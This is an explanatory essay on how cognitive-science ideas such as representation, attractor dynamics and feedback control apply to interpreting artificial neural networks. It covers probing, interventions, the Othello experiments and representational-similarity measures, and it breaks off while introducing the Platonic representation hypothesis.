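# Representation, dynamics and control: concepts from cognitive science in the analysis of artificial neural networks

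## What do representation, dynamics and control mean in cognitive science?

Cognitive science draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science to study the mind as something that takes in, stores and acts on information. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, have a long history in the field. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a simplified mathematical neuron in 1943 and proved that networks of these neurons can in principle compute any logical function. Most neural networks are now engineering products, but people who try to explain what happens inside them still use the field's vocabulary. They say that a network represents the tense of a verb, that its activity settles into an attractor, or that a correction to its activity is a kind of feedback control.

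Roughly, a representation is an internal state that stands for something. Dynamics is the way a system's state changes over time. In engineering, control means keeping some quantity at or near a target. Psychologists use "cognitive control" for something somewhat different, a person's ability to keep to a goal despite habit or distraction. The usual example is naming the ink colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself.

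### Three explanations of thought

Early cognitive science explained thinking as the application of rules to symbols, much as a digital computer runs a program. A program that stores "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" as structured strings can derive "Socrates is mortal" by matching the form of the strings, without using the meanings of the words.

Connectionists instead proposed networks of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result, and the network learns by changing the weights. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, attributes the revival of this approach in the 1980s to several innovations, including backpropagation (a method for working out how to adjust each weight to reduce an error) and distributed representations. In a distributed representation, a pattern across many units, rather than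 any single unit, stands for "dog", and a different pattern across the same units stands for "cat".

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks face a dilemma. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that rules can rearrange. Either connectionist networks lack such parts and their design doesn't explain this ability, or they have them and are just another way of building a symbol system. Millière thinks that modern networks weaken the dilemma because they acquire a fuzzy mechanism for binding values to variables, in which role and filler are only partly independent.

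A third group took its tools from the mathematics of change. The philosopher Tim van Gelder set out the programme in 1995. He held that cognition is "state-space evolution", the movement of a whole system through its possible states (quoted in Eliasmith, 1997, *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*). Scott Kelso's work on finger movements is an example of this kind of explanation. A person wagging both index fingers slowly can move them either in step or in alternation, but as the speed increases, the alternating pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into step. Kelso's model accounts for the switch without a stored instruction, using an equation in which one of two stable patterns loses its stability at a critical speed.

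According to Zednik (2011), people generally understand the dynamical approach as a search for laws and the other two as a search for mechanisms. The approaches are less distinct than this suggests. Eliasmith objects that connectionists describe their networks as both dynamical systems and computers, so their work falls on both sides of van Gelder's division between computational and dynamical theories. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, argued that a full account of cognition would need both computational and dynamical concepts.

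### The steam engine governor

Van Gelder made his case with a steam engine. The problem is to keep the engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. One could give the job to a small computer. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, reproduces van Gelder's list of its steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
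3. If they match, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure required, and calculate the valve adjustment that will produce it.
4. Adjust the valve and go back to step 1.

James Watt's centrifugal governor does the same job without any of this. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on the ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The device has no separate steps for measuring and calculating.

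The usual equation for the arms is

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine speed, n a gearing constant, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r friction. One prime marks a rate of change and two mark an acceleration. If the speed holds steady and the arms come to rest in a raised position, both θ′ and θ″ are zero and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). So each steady speed (above the minimum needed to lift the arms) has its own angle. While the speed is changing, though, the arms lag behind it.

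Van Gelder argued that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed, for four reasons. Engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Because the angle lags behind the speed, the two properly correlate only at equilibrium. The fourth reason, which he thought the deepest, is that the speed determines the angle while the angle, through the valve, determines the speed. He considered "standing for" too simple a relation to describe this mutual dependence.

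Bechtel answers each point. Engineers' explanation relies on one state standing in for another, whether or not they call it representation. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into a position that a linkage can use. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, but says that the valve also uses the information. A lagging indicator is slightly wrong, and any sensible account of representation has to allow for error. He also sees no reason why a state can't both stand for something and affect it.

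Bechtel seems to be right by his own definition of representation, but the answer depends heavily on that definition. If someone disconnected the linkage to the valve, the arms would still rise and fall with the speed, and an onlooker could still read the speed from them, but nothing in the engine would use their angle. The angle would then no longer be a representation if representation requires a user within the system, but it would still be one if carrying information is enough.

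It is also unclear what we can learn about minds from a governor. Eliasmith points out that the Turing machine, the abstract computer that plays the corresponding role for symbolic theories, is a mathematical object with proven equivalents. The governor is one physical device, and nobody has given a formal criterion for which other systems resemble it in the relevant way. Van Gelder also allowed that trajectories and attractors could serve as representations in minds, and Eliasmith reasonably asks why the governor wouldn't then have representations too.

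### Circuits, populations and levels

Neuroscientists have a related argument about what in the brain explains cognition. David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections from one nerve cell to the next, and John Hopfield, whose model networks store memories as stable patterns of activity across many cells. A Sherringtonian explains cognition by identifying the specific cells involved, the connections between them and the signals they pass. A Hopfieldian treats the activity of a whole population of cells as a point in a space and explains cognition by how that point moves, or by how one such space maps onto another.

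Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians explain the same experiment differently. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift in one direction while the rest move at random, and reports the direction with an eye movement. In the Sherringtonian explanation, cells in a visual area called MT respond to the motion, cells in a second area add up the evidence from MT, and the monkey decides when the total reaches a threshold. But many individual cells in the second area don't show this accumulation, although their combined activity does. A Hopfieldian therefore starts with the combined activity, which moves further along one axis when the motion is stronger and along another according to the monkey's choice.

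Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view. One of their main examples is a memory task in which the activity of a monkey's prefrontal cells varied in fewer independent ways on error trials than on correct ones. The number of independent ways is a property of the population, not of any single cell, so the explanation has to refer to the population. A Sherringtonian can reply that the wiring produces this variety. Barack and Krakauer don't deny this, but they treat the wiring as a further explanation, of why the space of population activity has its shape. More recordings might not settle this disagreement. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues organised a conference session to bring the two sides together, with Barack and Krakauer among the participants (*Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, 2023).

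A similar split exists in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up search for features and the circuits that connect them. Representation engineering is a top-down approach in which researchers locate a network's representation of a concept and edit it. According to the paper, the Hopfieldian view inspired representation engineering. The parallel with neuroscience is loose, since a "feature" in a network need not correspond to a single artificial neuron.

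It is easy to confuse this contrast with an older scheme, the three levels of analysis of the vision scientist David Marr. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register:

- **Computation:** what the system does. The register adds.
- **Representation and algorithm:** how it encodes the quantities and which steps it follows. It might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry.
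- **Implementation:** what physical parts carry out the steps, whether gears or silicon.

The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views each describe both the middle level (the algorithm) and the bottom level (its implementation), so circuits can't simply be assigned to the bottom level and population spaces to the middle one. A Sherringtonian algorithm consists of nodes passing signals, while a Hopfieldian algorithm consists of movement through a space.

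An artificial network's bottom level is in one sense completely accessible, because anyone with the weights can list every operation, but that list doesn't explain the middle level. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that without further interpretation, a researcher can only call the network's lists of numbers its representations and the whole calculation its algorithm. These descriptions are true but not very helpful.

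### States, attractors and stability

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules for how they change. The system's state is the values of all its variables at one moment. The state space contains every possible state and has one dimension per variable, so the firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment are a single point in a 100-dimensional space. The system is autonomous if its update rule stays the same at every step and it receives no changing input from outside.

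A one-variable example covers most of the remaining terms:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.25(x(t) − x(t)³)

A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself. Here that requires x − x³ = 0, which gives x = 0, x = 1 and x = −1. The slope of the rule at a fixed point, 1 + 0.25(1 − 3x²), is called the multiplier, and it is the factor by which one step stretches or shrinks a very small displacement from that point. At 0 the multiplier is 1.25, so a small displacement grows by a quarter at each step and the point is unstable. At 1 and −1 it is 0.5, so a small displacement halves at each step and both points are stable.

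If the system starts at 0.1, it reaches about 0.72 after ten steps and 0.98 after fifteen. If it starts at −0.1, it approaches −1 in the same way. The points 1 and −1 are attractors, meaning that nearby states converge to them and stay there. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that end up there, and every start between 0 and about 2.2 belongs to the basin of 1. A system that starts at exactly 0 stays there forever, so a system that has stopped moving may not have reached an attractor. A system that starts at exactly 3 alternates between 3 and −3 forever. The multiplier test can't detect this cycle because it only describes behavior near a fixed point.

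With several variables, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one variable now on another variable at the next step. The eigenvalues of the matrix play the part of the multiplier, and the largest of their absolute values is the spectral radius. If the spectral radius at a fixed point is below 1, small nudges die out in the end, though they may grow for a few steps first. If it is above 1, some nudges grow. At exactly 1 the test gives no verdict. (Many brain models run in continuous time and describe a rate of change instead of a next state. For those, the real parts of the eigenvalues must be below 0.)

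An attractor can be a single point, a loop that the state travels around forever, or a more complicated set on which the motion is chaotic. Real systems are noisy, so Khona and Fiete look for several signs together: the states keep to a small part of the space, they return there after a disturbance, and they remain there for a long time without help from outside. No brain circuit is strictly autonomous, so Khona and Fiete require only "effectively autonomous" dynamics, in which the inputs stay constant and do not favour some candidate attractor states over others. This condition matters because an input that holds the activity in place will make it look stable whether or not the circuit has an attractor.

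The dynamical tradition now uses attractors to explain representation. Schöner (2019), in *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, notes that people's eye movements bring in new visual input about three times a second, while perceptions and thoughts last much longer. Something must therefore sustain neural activity between inputs. He proposes a population of neurons with strong connections back to itself, whose attractor states represent the contents of the mind.

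### Feedback and setpoints

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target (the setpoint) of, say, 20 degrees, and turns on the heating if the room is colder. The heating changes the temperature, the temperature changes the next reading, and the reading changes the heating. This circular influence is called feedback. Engineers call the thermostat a closed-loop system because it measures the current state and responds to it. A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning is open loop. It may work well in ordinary weather, but it doesn't correct for an open window.

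Watt's governor is also a closed-loop controller, and *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* treats it as a textbook case. The desired speed is implicit in the governor's weights, lengths and linkages, which shows that the comparison with the setpoint need not be a separate step.

Control is easily confused with an attractor because both can return a system to the same state after a disturbance. A room with a thermostat returns to about 20 degrees, and a cup of coffee warmed up in that room also cools back to about 20 degrees, although the coffee has no setpoint and measures nothing. Such a return is evidence of stability, but showing control also requires finding the part that responds to the deviation and showing that the deviation persists or grows when that part is disconnected. Whether a controller must also contain a model of the thing it controls, as many people take the good regulator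 theorem to prove, is a separate question.

### Layers and tokens

A recurrent neural network is the easy case for all this mathematics. It holds a list of numbers, its activation, and at each step computes a new list from the old one and the current input:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))

Here h is the activation, u is the input and F is the network's rule, which uses the same weights at every step. When the input is constant, the network is an autonomous system, and its fixed points, basins and Jacobians have the same meanings as above.

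A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a second operation transforms each token's list separately, and the results are added to the list. The running total for a token is called its residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into probabilities for the next token, selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

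A researcher might use "the model's trajectory" to mean either of two different things. In a model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens, the layer trajectory is the path of one token's activation through the 32 layers in a single pass. The generation trajectory is the path of 100 points formed by the newest token's activation at one layer, say the twentieth, each time the model runs.

| | Layer trajectory | Generation trajectory |
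|---|---|---|
| What changes from step to step | the layer | the newest token |
| Weights | different at each step | the same at each step |
| Length | fixed by the number of layers | as long as the text |
| What else affects the next step | the activations of earlier tokens | the whole text so far |

Neither trajectory is an autonomous system in the textbook sense. The layer trajectory follows a different rule at each step and stops after 32 steps, so there is no long run in which states could converge. The generation trajectory repeats the same calculation, but the activation at layer 20 is only part of the state, so two moments with identical activations there can have different continuations if the earlier text differs. Looped models, which apply one block of layers several times before answering, are closer to a recurrent network.

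Researchers study these activations mainly by reading and changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. Davies and Khakzar caution that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the answers, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Even a probe that does find the property in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, just as an onlooker can read the engine's speed off the governor's arms without knowing whether the linkage is attached. Activation steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. If the vector and its strength stay the same whatever the model is doing, this is open-loop control, like the boiler on a timer.

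Concepts of representation, dynamics and control help explain a network only if it meets the assumptions behind them, so those assumptions need checking each time a concept is applied to a new kind of network. For example, an attractor explains how a memory can outlast the cue that started it only if the same rule is applied at every step and nearby states converge under that rule. If the weights change at every step, or an outside input holds the state in place, a plot of the activations may still look like convergence, but the attractor explanation does not apply.

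## When does an activation pattern count as a representation?

A layer's activations may carry information that nothing later in the network uses, just as the arms of Watt's governor would still rise and fall with engine speed if the valve linkage were disconnected. Many machine learning researchers would still call those activations a representation, because they use the word for any intermediate activation, but most philosophers require more than that.

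In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, set out the main meanings of "representation". They don't propose a single definition because they doubt that even they could all agree on one.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects of representation: information, usefulness, usable format and actual use. When a rat searches a maze for food, some activity in its brain carries information about the texture of the walls, meaning that the activity varies with the texture. This information doesn't help the rat find the food, though it would be useful if the rat wanted to climb out. Information can also be in a format that is hard to use. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple mechanism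 could make the identification. Researchers usually test for a usable format with a linear decoder, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Finally, the rat's brain may or may not use the information to decide what to do.

From these aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels, each with a different standard for calling something a representation.

At Level 1, representation as information, a state represents anything on which it statistically depends. A researcher can then ask what a layer retains about its input without settling a philosophical question. But by this standard a person's heart rate also represents their excitement, and no state can misrepresent anything. If someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes, they may reach to the left for a cup on their right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the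 cup is, but their brain activity carries as much information about the cup's position as before, so Level 1 gives no reason to call it wrong. Level 1 also allows a state to have too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, so by this standard it represents all of them.

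Level 2, representation as usable, adds that the information must be useful for the system's goals, in a usable format, or both. This lets a researcher explain how a system could do a task and describe its errors. For example, people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that outlets and faces produced identical activity in the brain's fusiform face area. At Level 1, this activity would represent "a face or a face-like outlet" and would never misrepresent anything. At Level 2, if the area's task is to help identify other people, the activity represents a face, so it misrepresents the outlet. But the researcher has assumed this task. Someone who assumes a different task or kind of decoder will find different representations, and Level 2 provides no way to decide who is right.

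Level 3, representation as used, requires the state to affect what the system does. There is good evidence of this for the fusiform face area, since electrical stimulation there makes people see face-like images and damage there impairs face recognition. But even a proven effect may not settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a region of its brain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether its activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that will matter only later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound but doesn't yet understand.

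Baker and colleagues insist that higher levels suit different questions from lower ones and are not better. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they thought at and which they published at. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers mean more by "representation" than their published evidence supports.

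### What a state is about

The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls a state a representation should explain how it functions as one. The firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun fire, but we learn nothing about guns by saying that the pin represents the trigger. The pin carries information and has effects, so Ramsey's requirement is a problem for anyone who thinks that these two properties are enough to make a state a representation.

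Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is a physical or computational state, from its content, which is what that state stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes interpretability researchers for using "feature" for both the vehicle, such as a direction in a network's activations, and the content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A theory of content explains why a given vehicle stands for that bridge and not for all red bridges.

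The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the ideas behind most such theories into two groups. Information principles explain what a state represents by its causes, and use principles explain it by its effects. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use principles handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations of a state equally plausible. Philosophers increasingly combine the two.

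In teleosemantic theories, a brain state's content also depends on its history, because the content depends on what evolution or learning selected the state to do. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Appealing to function makes error possible. If the frog strikes at a cardboard worm, a state whose function is to guide the frog to food has guided it to cardboard. The history of selection doesn't fully settle the content, though, because the frog's ancestors caught their food by responding to small moving objects, so "food" and "small moving object" both fit that history.

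Nicholas Shea's account sets more specific conditions. There must be a relation that the system can exploit, such as a correlation that holds for a reason and extends to new cases, or a match in structure like the one between a map and a town. The system must also have a task function, something it does robustly because selection or learning has stabilised it. A state represents a condition when the relation between them helps to explain how the system performs its task. Suppose that a network has learned to label photographs of cats, and one of its activation patterns correlates with both whiskers and indoor lighting. If the correlation with whiskers is what explains the correct labels, the pattern represents whiskers. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) looks for representations in patterns across a whole layer, not in single units,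 because it is the patterns that connect with what the network has learned to do.

### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. She takes the activations at one place in a model while it performs some task, and proposes that they represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
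- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

A probe can test for information. The amount of information that the activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured in bits, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe sets a minimum for the information. For example, if half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits on new sentences would then show that the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits about number.

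Testing whether a model uses information in its activations requires an intervention. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. A researcher alters the activations so that probes can no longer tell whether the subject is singular or plural. If both probabilities move to 50%, the model was probably using the information about number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still distinguishes singular from plural, and the researcher has disturbed something else.

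Harding requires the alteration to increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that plausibly approximates how the model decodes the property, because the model may not decode it the way any particular probe does. The alteration must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, almost unchanged.

The test for misrepresentation is similar, except that the researcher corrects the activations instead of removing information from them. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being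 grammatical, the explanation was right. I find this the most attractive part of the proposal, because it turns an abstract philosophical condition into a way to find out why a model failed.

In practice nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so Harding treats the tests as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that her criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Chalmers, too, sees the possibility of error as a condition that a good theory of content should meet, not as something that determines content. Harding's criteria do lose generality, but an experiment on one task rarely supports a claim about all tasks.

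### A property that a probe can read and the model ignores

Suppose a language model judges whether sentences are grammatical. A linear probe at layer 12 identifies whether the main verb is in the past or present tense with 96% accuracy. A researcher then removes tense from layer 12, so that the probe does no better than chance, and the model's judgments do not change.

| Level | Does layer 12 represent tense? | Why |
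|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Yes | The activations vary with tense |
| 2. Usable | Yes by format, arguably by usefulness | A linear probe can read tense, which matters for sentences such as "Yesterday she walks" |
| 3. Used | Not on this evidence | Removing tense changed nothing |

Both experimental results need checking before anyone relies on these answers. The probe may have scored 96% by memorising that "walked" is past and "sings" is present. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) explains that a control task is a randomised version of the real task, on which a probe can do well only by learning the task itself. Here the researcher could toss a coin for each verb and permanently label it A or B. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

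Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. If the probe scores 96% on tense and 93% on the coin-toss labels, its selectivity is only 3 points, and the tense score is weak evidence that the activations represent tense. If it scores 55% on the coin-toss labels instead, its selectivity is 41 points, and we can attribute more of its accuracy on tense to the activations.

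*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probing should estimate how much information the activations carry. This is a limited guide to representation because processing a sentence can't add information about it. A late layer never carries more information about tense than the text itself, but it can make that information easier to extract. A researcher who wants to know what the network contributes therefore has to consider the format of the information as well as the amount.

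The unchanged judgments could also mislead. The model might hold tense in a second form that the probe can't read, or recover it from another part of the network. The grammaticality of the test sentences might not depend on tense, which is why Harding recommends choosing inputs on which the property ought to matter. The same model might well use these activations to answer a question about when an event happened, even if it doesn't use them to judge grammar.

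Davies and Khakzar describe a strong assumption behind much probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Some well-known conclusions rest on probes alone. For example, researchers used probe accuracy at different layers to argue that BERT processes a sentence's surface features first, then its grammar and then its meaning. The probes show where each property becomes easy to read, but showing that BERT relies on these properties in that order would require interventions.

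### The Othello network

The best-known experiment to combine probes and interventions used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict the next move, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes that successfully predicted from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white.

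The researchers also changed the activations. As Chalmers describes it, one can take a pattern that a probe decodes as a black disc on square e4 and change it to the pattern for a white disc there. The network then makes moves that suit a white disc on e4. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's result alone, because the network's behaviour changes as one would expect if it were using a representation of the board.

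The original probes were non-linear, and linear probes for black and white did poorly. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

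c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t in any proportions, but it can't multiply them. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe will read "mine" easily and fail to read "black", although the activations contain all the information needed for both. A researcher who tried only the colour labels could have concluded that the board wasn't in a usable format.

Othello suits this kind of experiment because the researcher always knows the true position. Later work has applied the approach to text about small invented worlds. Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches names to countries. Together they can recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. The method still recovers only the kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance.

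### Does training give activations a function?

Teleosemantics and Shea's account both require a system's states to have functions, and training looks like a good source of such functions. It keeps the changes that reduce a network's errors, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help animals survive. Engineers also specify the training objective, so a network's task should be easier to identify than an animal's.

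Harding points out that modern language models complicate this. A model first learns to predict text, then goes through further training with other objectives. Users may later put a few examples in a prompt to get it to perform a task nobody trained it for. It isn't clear whether learning from a prompt stabilises a function in Shea's sense. If it doesn't, his account may not apply to some of the abilities that people most want to explain.

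Even if training does give activation patterns functions, the resulting content might concern only words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a pattern of activations is a representation when it corresponds appropriately to features of the input "and hence the external world". For a language model, the step from input to world is disputed because the input is text. A pattern that responds to sentences about Paris might represent the city, or only the way people use the word "Paris".

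Some philosophers and computer scientists hope that conceptual role can explain how a model trained on words represents the world. On this view, a state's content comes from its relations to other states. Harding notes that such a theory still needs either a separate account of reference or roles that extend outside the model. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the model's task must involve the world, and that the training after text prediction encourages tasks of this kind. Harding avoids the dispute by letting the researcher specify the task. This is enough to test whether a model uses a noun's grammatical number, but it doesn't show that the model's states would mean anything without a researcher to interpret them.

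The Othello result doesn't settle the matter either. The list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so a network can work out the position without contact with a real board, but text doesn't determine facts about Paris in the same way.

### From features to beliefs and goals

Chalmers thinks interpretability researchers should look for more than features. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start one. Philosophers call belief, desire and similar states propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", an automatic record of a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of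 winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Current methods supply only parts of such a log. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. These auxiliary networks redescribe each activation using a few units out of a very large number. The largest had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This is good evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge, but it doesn't show what the model believes about the bridge. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but as Chalmers says, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

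Another method comes closer to changing a model's beliefs. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model also advised people to travel to Rome to see it. But when it completed a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could usually do both, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

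Chalmers considers several objections to his proposal, the most obvious being that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires. He replies that researchers can attribute "generalized" attitudes to them, which don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. The reply makes the proposal easier to accept but also weaker, because knowing that a system has goals in the sense that a thermostat does tells us little about how else it resembles a person. Chalmers accepts that much of human psychology may not carry over to AI systems.

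Others object that a full account of the algorithm would predict a system's behaviour without mentioning attitudes. Chalmers agrees that it might predict better, but thinks that people would struggle to understand it and that it would leave out the system's reasons. Another objection is that language models contradict themselves too often to have beliefs. Chalmers answers that a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief, while one whose answer changes with the wording of the question may have no stable belief on that subject, as also happens with people.

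A more practical problem is how to check the log. Li and colleagues could train their probes because they knew where every disc was. To train a probe for goals in the same way, researchers would need examples in which they already knew the model's goals, but they have no independent way of identifying those goals.

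## What do comparisons of representational geometry show?

A probe needs labels, so it can only find properties that a researcher has thought of in advance. Researchers don't need labels to measure which inputs produce similar activations in a network and which produce different ones. This pattern of similarities is the network's representational geometry, and researchers can compare it with the geometry of another network or of a brain. Any activations that vary with the input have a geometry, so these comparisons start at the first of Baker and colleagues' three levels, where a representation only has to carry information.

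### From stimuli to a single score

Neuroscientists had a practical reason to want such a comparison. Nobody can match the cells of one monkey's visual cortex one to one with the cells of another's, let alone with the units of an artificial network or the readings of a brain scanner, each of which pools a great many cells. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares relations between stimuli and so needs no matching of units. With 50 photographs it works like this:

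1. Show the same 50 photographs to both systems.
2. Record the activity that each photograph produces. If one recording covers 200 cells and the other 4,000 units, each photograph becomes a point in a 200-dimensional space and a point in a 4,000-dimensional one.
3. Within each system, calculate the distance between the points for every pair of photographs. The 1,225 distances fill a 50-by-50 table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
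4. Correlate the 1,225 distances from one system with the 1,225 from the other.

In the last step, researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. A score of 1 then means that the two systems rank all the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the other common measure. Its linear version is

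CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two tables of activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The bars mean the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top of the fraction is large when units in one network rise and fall together with units in the other, and the bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. A simpler measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k stimuli closest to each stimulus in each network and reports what share of them the networks have in common.

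A small example shows how these measures differ. In network A, three stimuli are at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2). The distance is 1 between the first and second, 2 between the first and third, and √5 (about 2.24) between the second and third. Network B is A rotated by 90 degrees, with the stimuli at (0,0), (0,1) and (−2,0). Each unit responds differently than in A, but the distances are the same. In network C, the stimuli are at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,2), so the distances are 3, 2 and about 3.61, and the closest pair is the first and third stimuli instead of the first and second.

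| Compared with A | B (rotated) | C (stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA on rank order | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours shared (k = 1) | 1 | 0.67 |
| What a linear probe can read | the same | the same |

Correlating the distances instead of their ranks would lower C's RSA score from 0.5 to 0.04. Three stimuli are far too few for a real study, but enough to show that the score depends on choices unrelated to the networks.

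With ordinary straight-line distances, RSA and CKA are both unaffected by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform changes of scale. RSA on ranks is also unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of the distances. Both methods are sensitive to a stretch along one axis, which makes no difference to an ideal linear probe. For example, a probe that reads the first coordinate in A works in C if its weight is divided by three. C therefore has all of A's information in an equally usable format, although its geometry is different. The stretch could still matter in practice, because if both networks are equally noisy, C will confuse the first two stimuli less often than A does.

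### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either has to recover that world.

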